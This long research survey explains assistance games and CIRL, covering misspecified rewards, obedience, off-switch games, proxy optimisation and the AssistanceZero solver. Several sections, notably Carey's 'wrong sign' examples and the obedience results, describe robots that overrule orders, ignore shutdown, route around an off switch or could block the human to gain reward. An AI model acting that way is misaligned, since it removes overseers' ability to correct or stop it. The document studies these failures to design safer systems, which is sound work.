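Suppose that making any item, paperclip or staple, releases fumes that reduce its value to Harriet by 0.6, and that Robbie's model has no term for fumes. Robbie calculates that making 50 of each is worth 50 to her for every θ from 0 to 1. The true value is 50 − 100 × 0.6 = −10.

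Robbie is unsure about θ but certain about this action. If he could announce the batch and let Harriet stop him, he would expect to gain nothing, because she would accept the batch under every θ he considers possible. If asking has any downside, including the chance that she stops him by mistake, he does better not to ask. If she stops him anyway, her "no" is equally unlikely under every θ, so his belief about θ doesn't change.

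He wouldn't learn about the fumes from her own two items either. All three of her options contain two items, so the fumes take 1.2 off each option and don't change her choice, as long as she thinks only about her own round.

If Robbie's model now includes a 5% chance that each item does 0.6 of harm, he expects the mixed batch to be worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 10 = 47 if he goes ahead, and 47.5 if he asks a rational Harriet first. Asking is worth half a point, so he should do it as long as she gives the wrong answer less than about 1% of the time. Robbie's uncertainty protects Harriet only if Θ includes the possibility that the batch is bad for her.

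*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty rewards into those that give the right considerations the wrong weights, those that measure the wrong thing, and those that cover too narrow a domain. A cleaning robot's reward might put too little weight on noise, measure the dirt in the robot's bag instead of the dirt on the floor, or cover only the kitchen. A robot that is unsure about the weight of noise can learn to be quieter, but learning that weight will not make it clean the other rooms.

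### Orders that the robot can't explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how an incomplete list of features affects whether a robot obeys orders. In its game, a human orders an action at each step. The robot uses the order to update its estimate of θ and then decides whether to obey. The human gives orders according to the Boltzmann formula, so some are mistakes.

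If the robot's model is correct and it acts on the mean of its belief, it can expect to earn at least as much reward as a robot that always obeys. Unless the human is perfectly rational, the robot sometimes earns more by overruling her, and in the long run it obeys only her optimal orders. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would therefore take control away from her.

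Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong features, in a setting where the human chose among ten actions. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the right ones, and still eventually earned as much reward as possible. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed.

This happens because a robot of this type follows an order only if some θ makes it the best one. A robot with fewer features can explain fewer orders this way, so more of them look like mistakes. In the game with fumes, no θ makes "stop" the best order, so Robbie would refuse it even the first time.

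A wrong β did less damage than a missing feature. If a robot acts on the single θ that makes the human's orders most likely, and thinks she is half as reliable as she is, it estimates every weight at twice its size but still chooses the same action. Confusing θ with β does no harm here because only the ratios between the weights matter, and the varied orders reveal those ratios. Harriet's choices, by contrast, reveal only how far one product is ahead of the other. A wrong β can still mislead a robot that acts on the mean of its belief, because β determines how quickly the evidence outweighs its prior.

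Milli and colleagues also designed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether the order is best under the estimate. If the feature list is complete, nearly every order should pass. If too many fail, the robot concludes that something is missing and obeys every order from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

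### A wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the test would miss some errors. In its example, a robot registers two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always chooses the good one. The robot predicts her perfectly because it sees no difference between the two, so it passes the test, but when it acts alone it always does the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down while appearing to understand the human.

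Carey's main examples involve a programmer's mistake. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1. In one robot out of ten, the minus sign has become a plus. When θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but a faulty robot's formula gives 54.

A faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but it believes the risky action is worth at least 2 either way, so no order can persuade it to choose the safe one. The resulting disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever she does. An off switch worth 0 doesn't help, because a faulty robot has no more reason to obey a shutdown order than any other.

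Carey considers three repairs. One is to hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action and, if the robot starts the risky one, order it to shut down. She gets 1 point from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the shutdown switch doesn't work on some route to the risky outcome, a faulty robot will take that route.

Another repair is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then robots that work properly also shut down and achieve nothing. The last repair is to make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the robot would expect from carrying on. A faulty robot then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it has even a tiny drawback, but gets round it if doing so brings a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

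These games are designed to fail, and their one-in-ten chance of a faulty robot is chosen for that purpose, so they don't show how often real systems would fail this way. Carey would rather use a small shutdown module that engineers can verify than rely on the off-switch theorem. The module should be able to override the rest of the system, and the robot should have no reason to remove it even if the robot's prior or reward function is wrong.

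### Optimising part of what matters

The damage can also build up gradually, after the robot has seemed to do well for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives the robot a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

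In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total first rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1, below its starting value. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so it cannot be used to tell when to stop.

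Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could still trade a little of it for more of something in the proxy, so the optimisation would not have converged.

The size of the loss depends on how low the missing attributes can go. In the example they stopped at zero, which limited the loss. A second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if, roughly, ever larger amounts of some attributes can't make up for ever lower amounts of others. Then for any level of utility, however low, the robot will push the person's utility below it if a missing attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds for every proxy that leaves something out, so choosing better which attributes to mention doesn't remove the danger.

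Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has a fixed objective. Making it uncertain about the weights, such as how much revenue matters compared with engagement, would not help, because it would then act on an average of proxies, none of which includes well-being.

### More features, and more questions

One remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to let the reward refer to the whole state of the world, so that the robot can avoid disturbing things nobody has told it about. Another is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. In the example, a designer who stepped in when all four attributes stood at 5 would keep the full 20 points. A robot too weak to push the proxy far would also do less damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several works on limiting a system's power to optimise.

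Regular corrections help only if the robot keeps accepting them. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a 100-round off-switch game in which the robot can propose two actions. If the human rejects the first by telling the robot to shut down, the robot does better to stay on and propose the second. The post fixes this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". She can then reject one proposal without ending the game, so an order to shut down means she has no use for the other action either.

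Milli and colleagues advise including too many features rather than too few, but each new feature gives the robot another way to explain the same behaviour. A robot that includes fumes as a feature can't learn about them from Harriet's choice of two items. It would need different evidence, such as an offer to make fewer items or a complaint about the smell.

A commenter on the post argued that human error does little harm if the robot knows exactly how people err, and that the real danger is a wrong model of people. One of the post's authors agreed that this is a severe problem and described two approaches. Researchers can try to build more accurate models of people, or they can build systems that work despite inaccurate ones, perhaps by keeping the system uncertain among several models of how people choose. The author preferred the second approach because it seems impossible to remove every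 error from a model of a person. But if all the robot's models leave out the same human mistake, the robot will not discover it by being unsure which model is right.

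## Solving games with many possible goals, 2017 to 2026

If Robbie's list of features had included fumes, Harriet might have avoided a batch worth −10. But each extra feature adds a number to θ, which makes the game harder to solve.

### How the cost grows

The paperclip game is simple enough to solve by algebra. For most games, a computer has to round θ to a grid, such as the 101 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The coordinator from the 2016 proof then picks a rule that gives Harriet an action for each value. With three actions, there are 3¹⁰¹ such rules, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of these rules make no sense, such as one that alternates between staples and paperclips as θ rises, but a solver that treats the game as an ordinary POMDP has to evaluate them all.

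With two unknown numbers and 101 values for each, the grid has 10,201 points, and with three it has 1,030,301. If there are three actions, the larger grid allows 3 to the power of 1,030,301 rules, a number with about 490,000 digits. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of points. In 2018, researchers found an exact method that avoids searching through every rule. The growth in points is harder to handle, and the largest games so far have needed approximations.

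### A robot that expects teaching

The 2016 solution also assumes that the human is perfectly rational and coordinates with the robot before the game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced both assumptions with a model from research on how people teach each other. In this model, the human is *pedagogic*, meaning she considers what the robot will learn from her actions. The robot is *pragmatic*, meaning it expects her to do this and interprets her actions accordingly. A *literal* robot, by contrast, uses ordinary IRL and assumes that she acts without considering what it will learn.

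The pedagogic human follows the Boltzmann formula, but with the robot's belief b among the things that affect the value of an action:

P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b, a; θ)).

She also sees the robot's current action before choosing, which the formula leaves out. Q depends on how the robot will interpret a, and the robot interprets a by applying Bayes' rule to this same formula. Fisac and colleagues therefore look for choice probabilities and an interpretation that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the last step of the game.

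In one test game, a human wants to cook a meal and the robot doesn't know which. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Suppose she wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot given the same actions never works out what she wants.

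Fisac and colleagues then solved a version with four recipes that the robot considered equally likely. The table gives the chance that the pair cook the right one.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The reward is 1 for the right meal and 0 for anything else. At β = 1, a human with two options would therefore choose certain success over certain failure only 73% of the time, which helps explain why both pairs do badly. At β = 5, teaching more than doubles the success rate.

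The experiment used a toy kitchen with three ingredients and simulated humans who behaved exactly as the robot expected. The method also doesn't always give a unique answer, since a backward code like the one in the paperclip game can be an equilibrium too. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people usually settle on the more obvious code, and that robots will need to account for this.

### Choosing her action for one θ at a time

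Malik and colleagues removed the need to list rules. Suppose the robot has settled on a complete plan, including its reply to everything the human might do. Let V(θ, a) be the total reward if her parameter is θ, she takes action a, and the robot follows its plan. A rule δ gives her an action δ(θ) for each θ, so the rule is worth

Σ b(θ)·V(θ, δ(θ)),

where b(θ) is the robot's belief and the sum runs over all θ. Each term depends on only one entry of the rule. The best rule therefore consists of the best action for each θ, chosen separately:

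max over δ of Σ b(θ)·V(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ)·[max over a of V(θ, a)].

In the paperclip game, for example, once Robbie's replies are fixed, a Harriet with θ = 0.49 makes one paperclip and one staple, regardless of what she would have done with θ = 0.2.

The plan ties Robbie's reply directly to the human's action, so once the plan is fixed, her choice under one θ can't change the reply she gets under another. Robbie's interpretation of her action does depend on what she would have done under every other θ, but the solver accounts for this when it compares plans, since the best plan is the one whose replies suit the people who send each signal.

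In the paperclip game, Robbie has three possible replies to each of three actions, which makes 27 plans. For each plan, the solver compares three actions at 101 values of θ. It therefore evaluates 8,181 combinations, compared with the coordinator's 10⁴⁸ rules.

In longer games, the same step goes inside the standard update for solving POMDPs, which works backwards from the end. Let α_σ(x, θ) be the worth of plan σ in world state x if the parameter is θ. Then

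α_σ(x, θ) = R(x; θ) + γ·max over a of E[α_σ(a)(x′, θ)],

where x′ is the next state and σ(a) is the rest of the plan after she does a. Malik and colleagues prove that this still finds an optimal solution and that each update costs less by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|. The human needn't be rational, either. If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, an average over her actions replaces the maximum. Any other model of her will do too, as long as her choices depend only on these values.

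Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game in which each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing at each step. With two ingredients and m recipes, each player has three actions and the coordinator has 3 × 3ᵐ.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Time with the standard update | Time with the new update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
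| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. When the game had a third ingredient, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

The number of plans still grows quickly with the length of the game. If both players have three actions, there are 3 plans for one step, 81 for two, about 1.6 million for three and over 10¹⁹ for four. Solvers discard plans that are never best, but long games still need approximations. Malik and colleagues also adapted POMCP, a method that samples possible futures instead of working through them all. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the adapted version averaged 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP and 0.51 for a rival method. These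 averages varied a lot. With six or seven ingredients, only the adapted version could solve the game.

One of these games had about 10¹⁰ states, which is a lot for an exact theory of teaching, but most of them came from counting ingredients. The robot never had to consider more than a few recipes, and every plan still needed a separate value for each of them.

### Ten to the power of 400 houses

A game with a realistic number of goals has too many to list. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built such a game for *AssistanceZero*, using a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A human wants to build a particular house, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. A player can move, place a block or break one, which gives over 20,000 possible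 actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

Here θ is the whole house, and about 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible. Laidlaw and colleagues say that earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Each action that brings the building one step closer to the plan earns 1 point, and each action that takes it one step further away loses 1 point. The houses came from a collection people built in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some aside for testing.

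They simplified the other half of the game by having the human follow a fixed policy, and the assistant learns the best response to it. This makes her part of the environment and turns the game into a single-player POMDP, as in Fern and colleagues' 2014 model. The assistant can still learn from her actions, but she can't change how she communicates as the assistant improves.

They first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error. The resulting policy could build a house when given the plan, but was useless without it. Early in training, nearly every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward made this worse because it also rose and fell with the human's actions.

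Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that using this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and the next state after each move, and the assistant knows neither, because both depend on the human's goal. AssistanceZero therefore has a network with four outputs:

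- which actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from here on
- what the human will do next
- which type of block the plan has at each location.

The last output lets the algorithm handle 10⁴⁰⁰ goals without listing individual houses. It gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of an action, because the reward counts each location separately. If the network gives stone a probability of p at an empty location, placing stone there has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The assistant should therefore place stone when p is 80%, since the expected reward is 0.6, but wait and watch when p is 40%, since it is −0.2.

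The probabilities for different locations depend on each other, since a wall that is stone at one end is probably stone at the other. The network accounts for this by revising all its predictions after each action. When the human breaks one block from the top of a wall, the assistant can infer that the whole wall is too high and break the rest of the row.

To train the network, the assistant plays many simulated games, using search to choose its moves. The network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the later rewards, the human's actions and the true house. A separate loss term keeps it from forgetting earlier houses while it learns about recent ones. Without that term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%. Without a memory of earlier steps, the share fell to about zero, as one would expect when all the evidence about θ lies in the human's past actions.

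The following results come from 1,000 games per assistant, with unfamiliar houses and a simulated human who imitates real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose its moves directly from the network, without any search. The search therefore helped only during training, and extra computing time during play doesn't explain the advantage.

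### A model of the builder

An assistant that has only helped a simulated human may be no use to a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, with an experienced player as the assistant in half of the games, and compared eight models of how people build.

Two of the models were trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward. One was close to a Boltzmann chooser, the standard assumption in much of the work on CIRL. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast. Real players had completed 42% of a house after five minutes alone, while the model based on AlphaZero had completed 97%. Three models that only imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly, because their small errors added up. The best of them had completed 17% after five minutes.

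The other three combined imitation with search, and the best completed 44%, close to the real figure. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the combined models produced the best assistants and the reward-maximising ones the worst. The choice of human model matters here even though the reward has the right form.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the best combined model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training AI systems. One learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated games in which the plan was hidden from it, and acted only on high-confidence predictions, much as a code-completion tool does. The other started from that predictor and learned to imitate the experienced player who had assisted in the recordings. The simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone. The other two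 assistants reduced this by only 4 or 5, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179 and built 26% of the house.

The comparison is not quite even, because the imitator learned from only nine recorded games, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. They argue that RLHF doesn't suit the game, because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and people can't easily judge whether one step left was more helpful than one step up.

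Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varied order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed that it learned from corrections.

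These results show that a huge Θ does not necessarily make the problem intractable. But the test was modest, with sixteen people building small houses, and the game is unusually easy for the assistant. Every block gives separate evidence about θ, a wrong block loses one point and is easy to remove, and the designers know what a correct house is. The network could learn to guess plans because the simulator revealed the true plan for every training game, whereas nobody can supply the true θ for a thousand real households. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as θ, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete, but they have not tried this.

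### The best that a fast algorithm can guarantee

There is no proof that AssistanceZero's assistant is close to the best possible. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave such a guarantee for a simpler game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, and showed that a better guarantee probably cannot be achieved.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game of many short rounds. In each, the human sees her θ for that round and acts, the assistant sees her action and replies, and both players receive and see the reward. θ can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. They compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. The human's policy gives an action for each θ, and the assistant's gives a reply to each action.

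Their algorithms are guaranteed to reach 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that total, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. Their running time is polynomial in the number of actions and the number of possible values of θ.

The 63% comes from an old problem about covering things with sets. Suppose a human has six possible moods and a robot can play three records. The first record suits moods 1 to 3, the second suits moods 4 to 6, and the third suits moods 2 to 5. The human can signal to the robot by ringing a bell once or twice, with no penalty. Two signals let the robot use only two records, and the best pair is the first and second, which together cover all six moods. If the robot instead starts with the third record because it suits the most moods, it covers four and can add only one more with a second record, for five out of six.

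With k signals, each pick of the record that adds the most new moods closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The algorithm of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues is more elaborate because a human's signals may also increase or reduce the reward, but it relies on the same diminishing returns. Like Malik and colleagues, they let the human choose her best action for each θ separately once the assistant's replies are fixed.

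In 1998 Feige proved that finding more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any covering problem into an assistance game, as in the example with the records. They conclude that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with a similarly small shortfall unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly, and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. Most computer scientists think RP is smaller than NP.

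This worst-case limit doesn't apply when θ is a single number, the reward is linear in θ, and sending a signal doesn't reduce the reward. Each of the robot's actions is then best on one interval, so a solver can cut the line into k intervals and assign one action to each. It can find the best cuts in polynomial time by working along the line from one end. This works because the values of θ are ordered, unlike the moods in a hard covering problem.

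The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. Over T rounds, the shortfall grows roughly like T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round falls tenfold only when T grows 10,000-fold. If the players agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows roughly like √T, and T needs to grow only a hundredfold for the same improvement. For a game in which each player has three actions, the bound without a code is about 9·T^(3/4)·log(3T) if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The bound then rules out earning nothing only after more than a billion rounds, though real play could improve much sooner.

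The assistant's half of the method is easy to implement. For each human action, the assistant keeps a separate record of which replies have recently earned the most reward. The human's half is less realistic, because she has to compute a good pair of policies from all the past values of θ, follow her policy from that pair, and rarely change it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the original CIRL case, a long game in which θ stays the same.

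### Solving a game in one step

Also in July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked instead for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their block-stacking game, the first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each block placed correctly earns 1 point, and each misplaced block loses 1.

Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the first shape. A literal robot expects a block at the side every time if she wants the first shape and half the time if she wants the second, so seeing one changes its belief to

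b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

For example, if b is 0.1, this is only 18%. The robot completes the first shape only if the result is above 50%, which requires b to be above a third. The formula assumes that she makes no mistakes, so greater reliability can't raise this maximum. If b is below a third, the robot completes the second shape whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past the ceiling by modeling a human who anticipates a slightly unreliable literal robot. In an example with b = 0.2, the robot chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A block on top shows that she wants the second shape, and the robot then correctly adds one at the side 88% of the time. After a block at the side, it adds one on top only 66% of the time. If she wants the second shape, a block on top is therefore worth 1.76 to her and a block at the side 1.32, although she would be indifferent if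 building alone. If she wants the first shape, the side is worth 0.68 and the top −0.24.

The two goals now call for different actions, so a pragmatic robot that expects this reasoning can tell them apart. If the human chooses between these values with β = 5, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the first shape from 20% to 71%. With β = 20, the belief rises above 99.9%.

The literal robot has to be slightly unreliable. If it never made a mistake, it would build the second shape whatever she did, so both actions would be worth the same to her and neither could serve as a signal.

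The calculation takes time proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ| and doesn't search through plans or beliefs. For the games it covers, the method finds an optimal solution to the whole game, however long. But every goal needs its own signal, so there can't be more goals than human actions. Harriet's three actions could distinguish only three values of θ. The method is fast partly because it applies only when Θ is small. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it in simulation on the two shapes, so this is another toy result.

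### People who do not teach

In 2019 Milli and Dragan objected that a pragmatic robot may be more sensitive to errors in its model of people, because it can misread someone who isn't trying to teach it.

The block game is simple enough to calculate how often a literal or a pragmatic robot builds the shape a person wants. Suppose 20% of people want the first shape, 80% want the second, and nobody makes mistakes. A literal robot always builds the second shape, so it is right 80% of the time whether people teach or not. A pragmatic robot builds the first shape after a block at the side and the second after a block on top, so it is always right if everyone teaches. If nobody does, half of those who want the second shape put their block at the side and get the wrong one, so the robot is right only 60% of the time.

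| | Nobody teaches | Everybody teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of the people teach. If more than a third wanted the first shape, the two robots would behave identically, so the objection matters only when the literal robot remains below its best possible performance.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control. In the block game, anyone can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by choosing where to put a block, while nobody can get the first shape from the literal robot. This is a good argument when people use the same robot every day, because someone who gets the wrong shape once can put her block on top next time. The extra control doesn't help someone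 who uses the robot only once or never finds out why it went wrong.

There is little evidence about how people actually behave. In a simulation by Malik and colleagues with four recipes, the pair cooked the right meal over 90% of the time when the human taught. When she didn't, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she wasn't. Some of that drop must come from her giving the robot less information, so not all of it comes from the robot misreading her. Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study, which they call very preliminary, and found some signs that real people do teach robots.

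A robot doesn't have to assume that everyone teaches or that nobody does. If it thinks that a share t of people teach, a block at the side raises its belief in the first shape to

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − t)/2).

With b at 0.2, this exceeds one half when t does, so the robot switches to the pragmatic reading exactly when that reading becomes the better choice. But it needs a good estimate of t, and t may change as people get used to the robot.

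## Whether one person's values fit a scalar reward

A faster solver does not help if the person's real reward is missing from the possibilities that the robot considers. In the game with fumes, those possibilities lacked a feature. The robot can also know every feature but be wrong about how they combine.

### Matched pairs

In an invented variant of the paperclip game, Harriet can use paperclips and staples only in matched pairs, so p paperclips and q staples are worth min(p, q) to her. Robbie still assumes they are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. After seeing which two items she makes, he can make 90 staples, 40 of each or 90 paperclips.

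Harriet makes one of each, because two of the same product are worth nothing to her. Robbie expects an expert demonstration, so he concludes that θ is 0.5. At that value, 40 of each would be worth 40 and 90 of either would be worth 45. He makes 90 paperclips, which add nothing to the one pair she already has. Making 40 of each would have given her 40 more pairs.

She couldn't have prevented this by making something else. For every θ, one of the two single-product batches is worth at least 45, so Robbie never chooses the mixed batch. More evidence about θ wouldn't help either, since no value of θ describes her preferences.

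However, min(p, q) is a single number, so a scalar reward can describe what Harriet wants. Robbie only needs to consider a larger family of rewards. Suppose he starts with a 10% belief that she wants matched pairs, spreads the other 90% evenly over θ, and expects her to choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 5. Someone who wants matched pairs would make one of each 99% of the time, while someone with one of the θ rewards would do so 12% of the time on average. Seeing Harriet make one of each therefore raises his belief in matched pairs to 48%. The mixed batch is worth 40 in either case, while 90 paperclips are worth 45 on average under the θ rewards and nothing if she wants matched pairs. Robbie should therefore make the mixed batch once his belief in matched pairs exceeds one in nine.

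### Five conditions

A larger family of rewards is not always enough to represent one person's values. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals fit this description.

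They start from preferences instead of numbers. A person compares *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and also lotteries that lead to different histories with known probabilities. Four of their five conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
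- *Transitivity*: if she prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, she prefers coffee to water.
- *Independence*: mixing both options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change her preference. If she prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a 30% chance of coffee to a 30% chance of tea when she gets water otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if tea is between coffee and water in her ranking, some lottery between coffee and water is exactly as good as tea.

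Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the expected value of some utility function ranks all lotteries as she does. The continuity axiom lets us assign numbers to her preferences. If coffee has a utility of 1 and water 0, and she is indifferent between tea and a 70% chance of coffee, otherwise water, then tea has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so, as Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a utility such as 4.3 has meaning only through the ranking that the utilities produce.

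This gives one number for a whole history, but a robot needs one for each step. A designer can always define the reward of a step as the change in utility it causes, but that change may depend on the whole history so far. In the matched-pairs game, for example, a staple is worth 1 if there is a spare paperclip and 0 otherwise. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which concerns time.

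They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any step t and any two histories A and B. Putting t in front of both must multiply the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on A or B. In terms of lotteries, she must be indifferent between these two:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B alone otherwise
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A alone otherwise.

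Harriet violates this axiom if the robot's record of a step shows only which item someone made. Let t be making a paperclip, A making a staple and B making another paperclip. With γ = 1, the first lottery gives her both a paperclip and a staple half the time and the second never does, so she isn't indifferent. Other values of γ change the odds but not the conclusion. If the record also shows the stock on her desk, the violation disappears, because making a staple when there is a spare paperclip on the desk is then a different step from making one when the desk is empty.

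Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that the utility of step t followed by history h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

Here the discount can vary from step to step. A CIRL game uses the same γ throughout, so it can represent somewhat fewer goals.

The result also depends on how preferences between histories become preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is better than another if, from some moment on, she always prefers the histories it has produced so far to the other's. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice but only one of several.

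A more familiar objection is that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from how they behave in pursuing it. That is a good answer for a designer who writes the goal down, but a CIRL robot has to infer the goal from behaviour, so it must decide which violations are mistakes and which reflect what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can't decide this from behaviour alone.

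### Two lamps

The fifth axiom explains several results that seem at first to count against scalar reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours, and a partial ranking of trajectories. It proves that each way can specify tasks that no Markov reward captures. It also gives polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and correctly report when none does.

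One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. For example, suppose a robot goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall and sets the lamp in each room to red or blue. Harriet wants the lamps to be different colors but doesn't mind which is red.

A Markov reward assigns a fixed amount to each colour in each room. Let K_red be the robot's discounted total reward in the kitchen if it always chooses red there, and define K_blue, H_red and H_blue in the same way. The two acceptable policies have totals of K_red + H_blue and K_blue + H_red. The two unacceptable ones have totals of K_red + H_red and K_blue + H_blue. The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable totals, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

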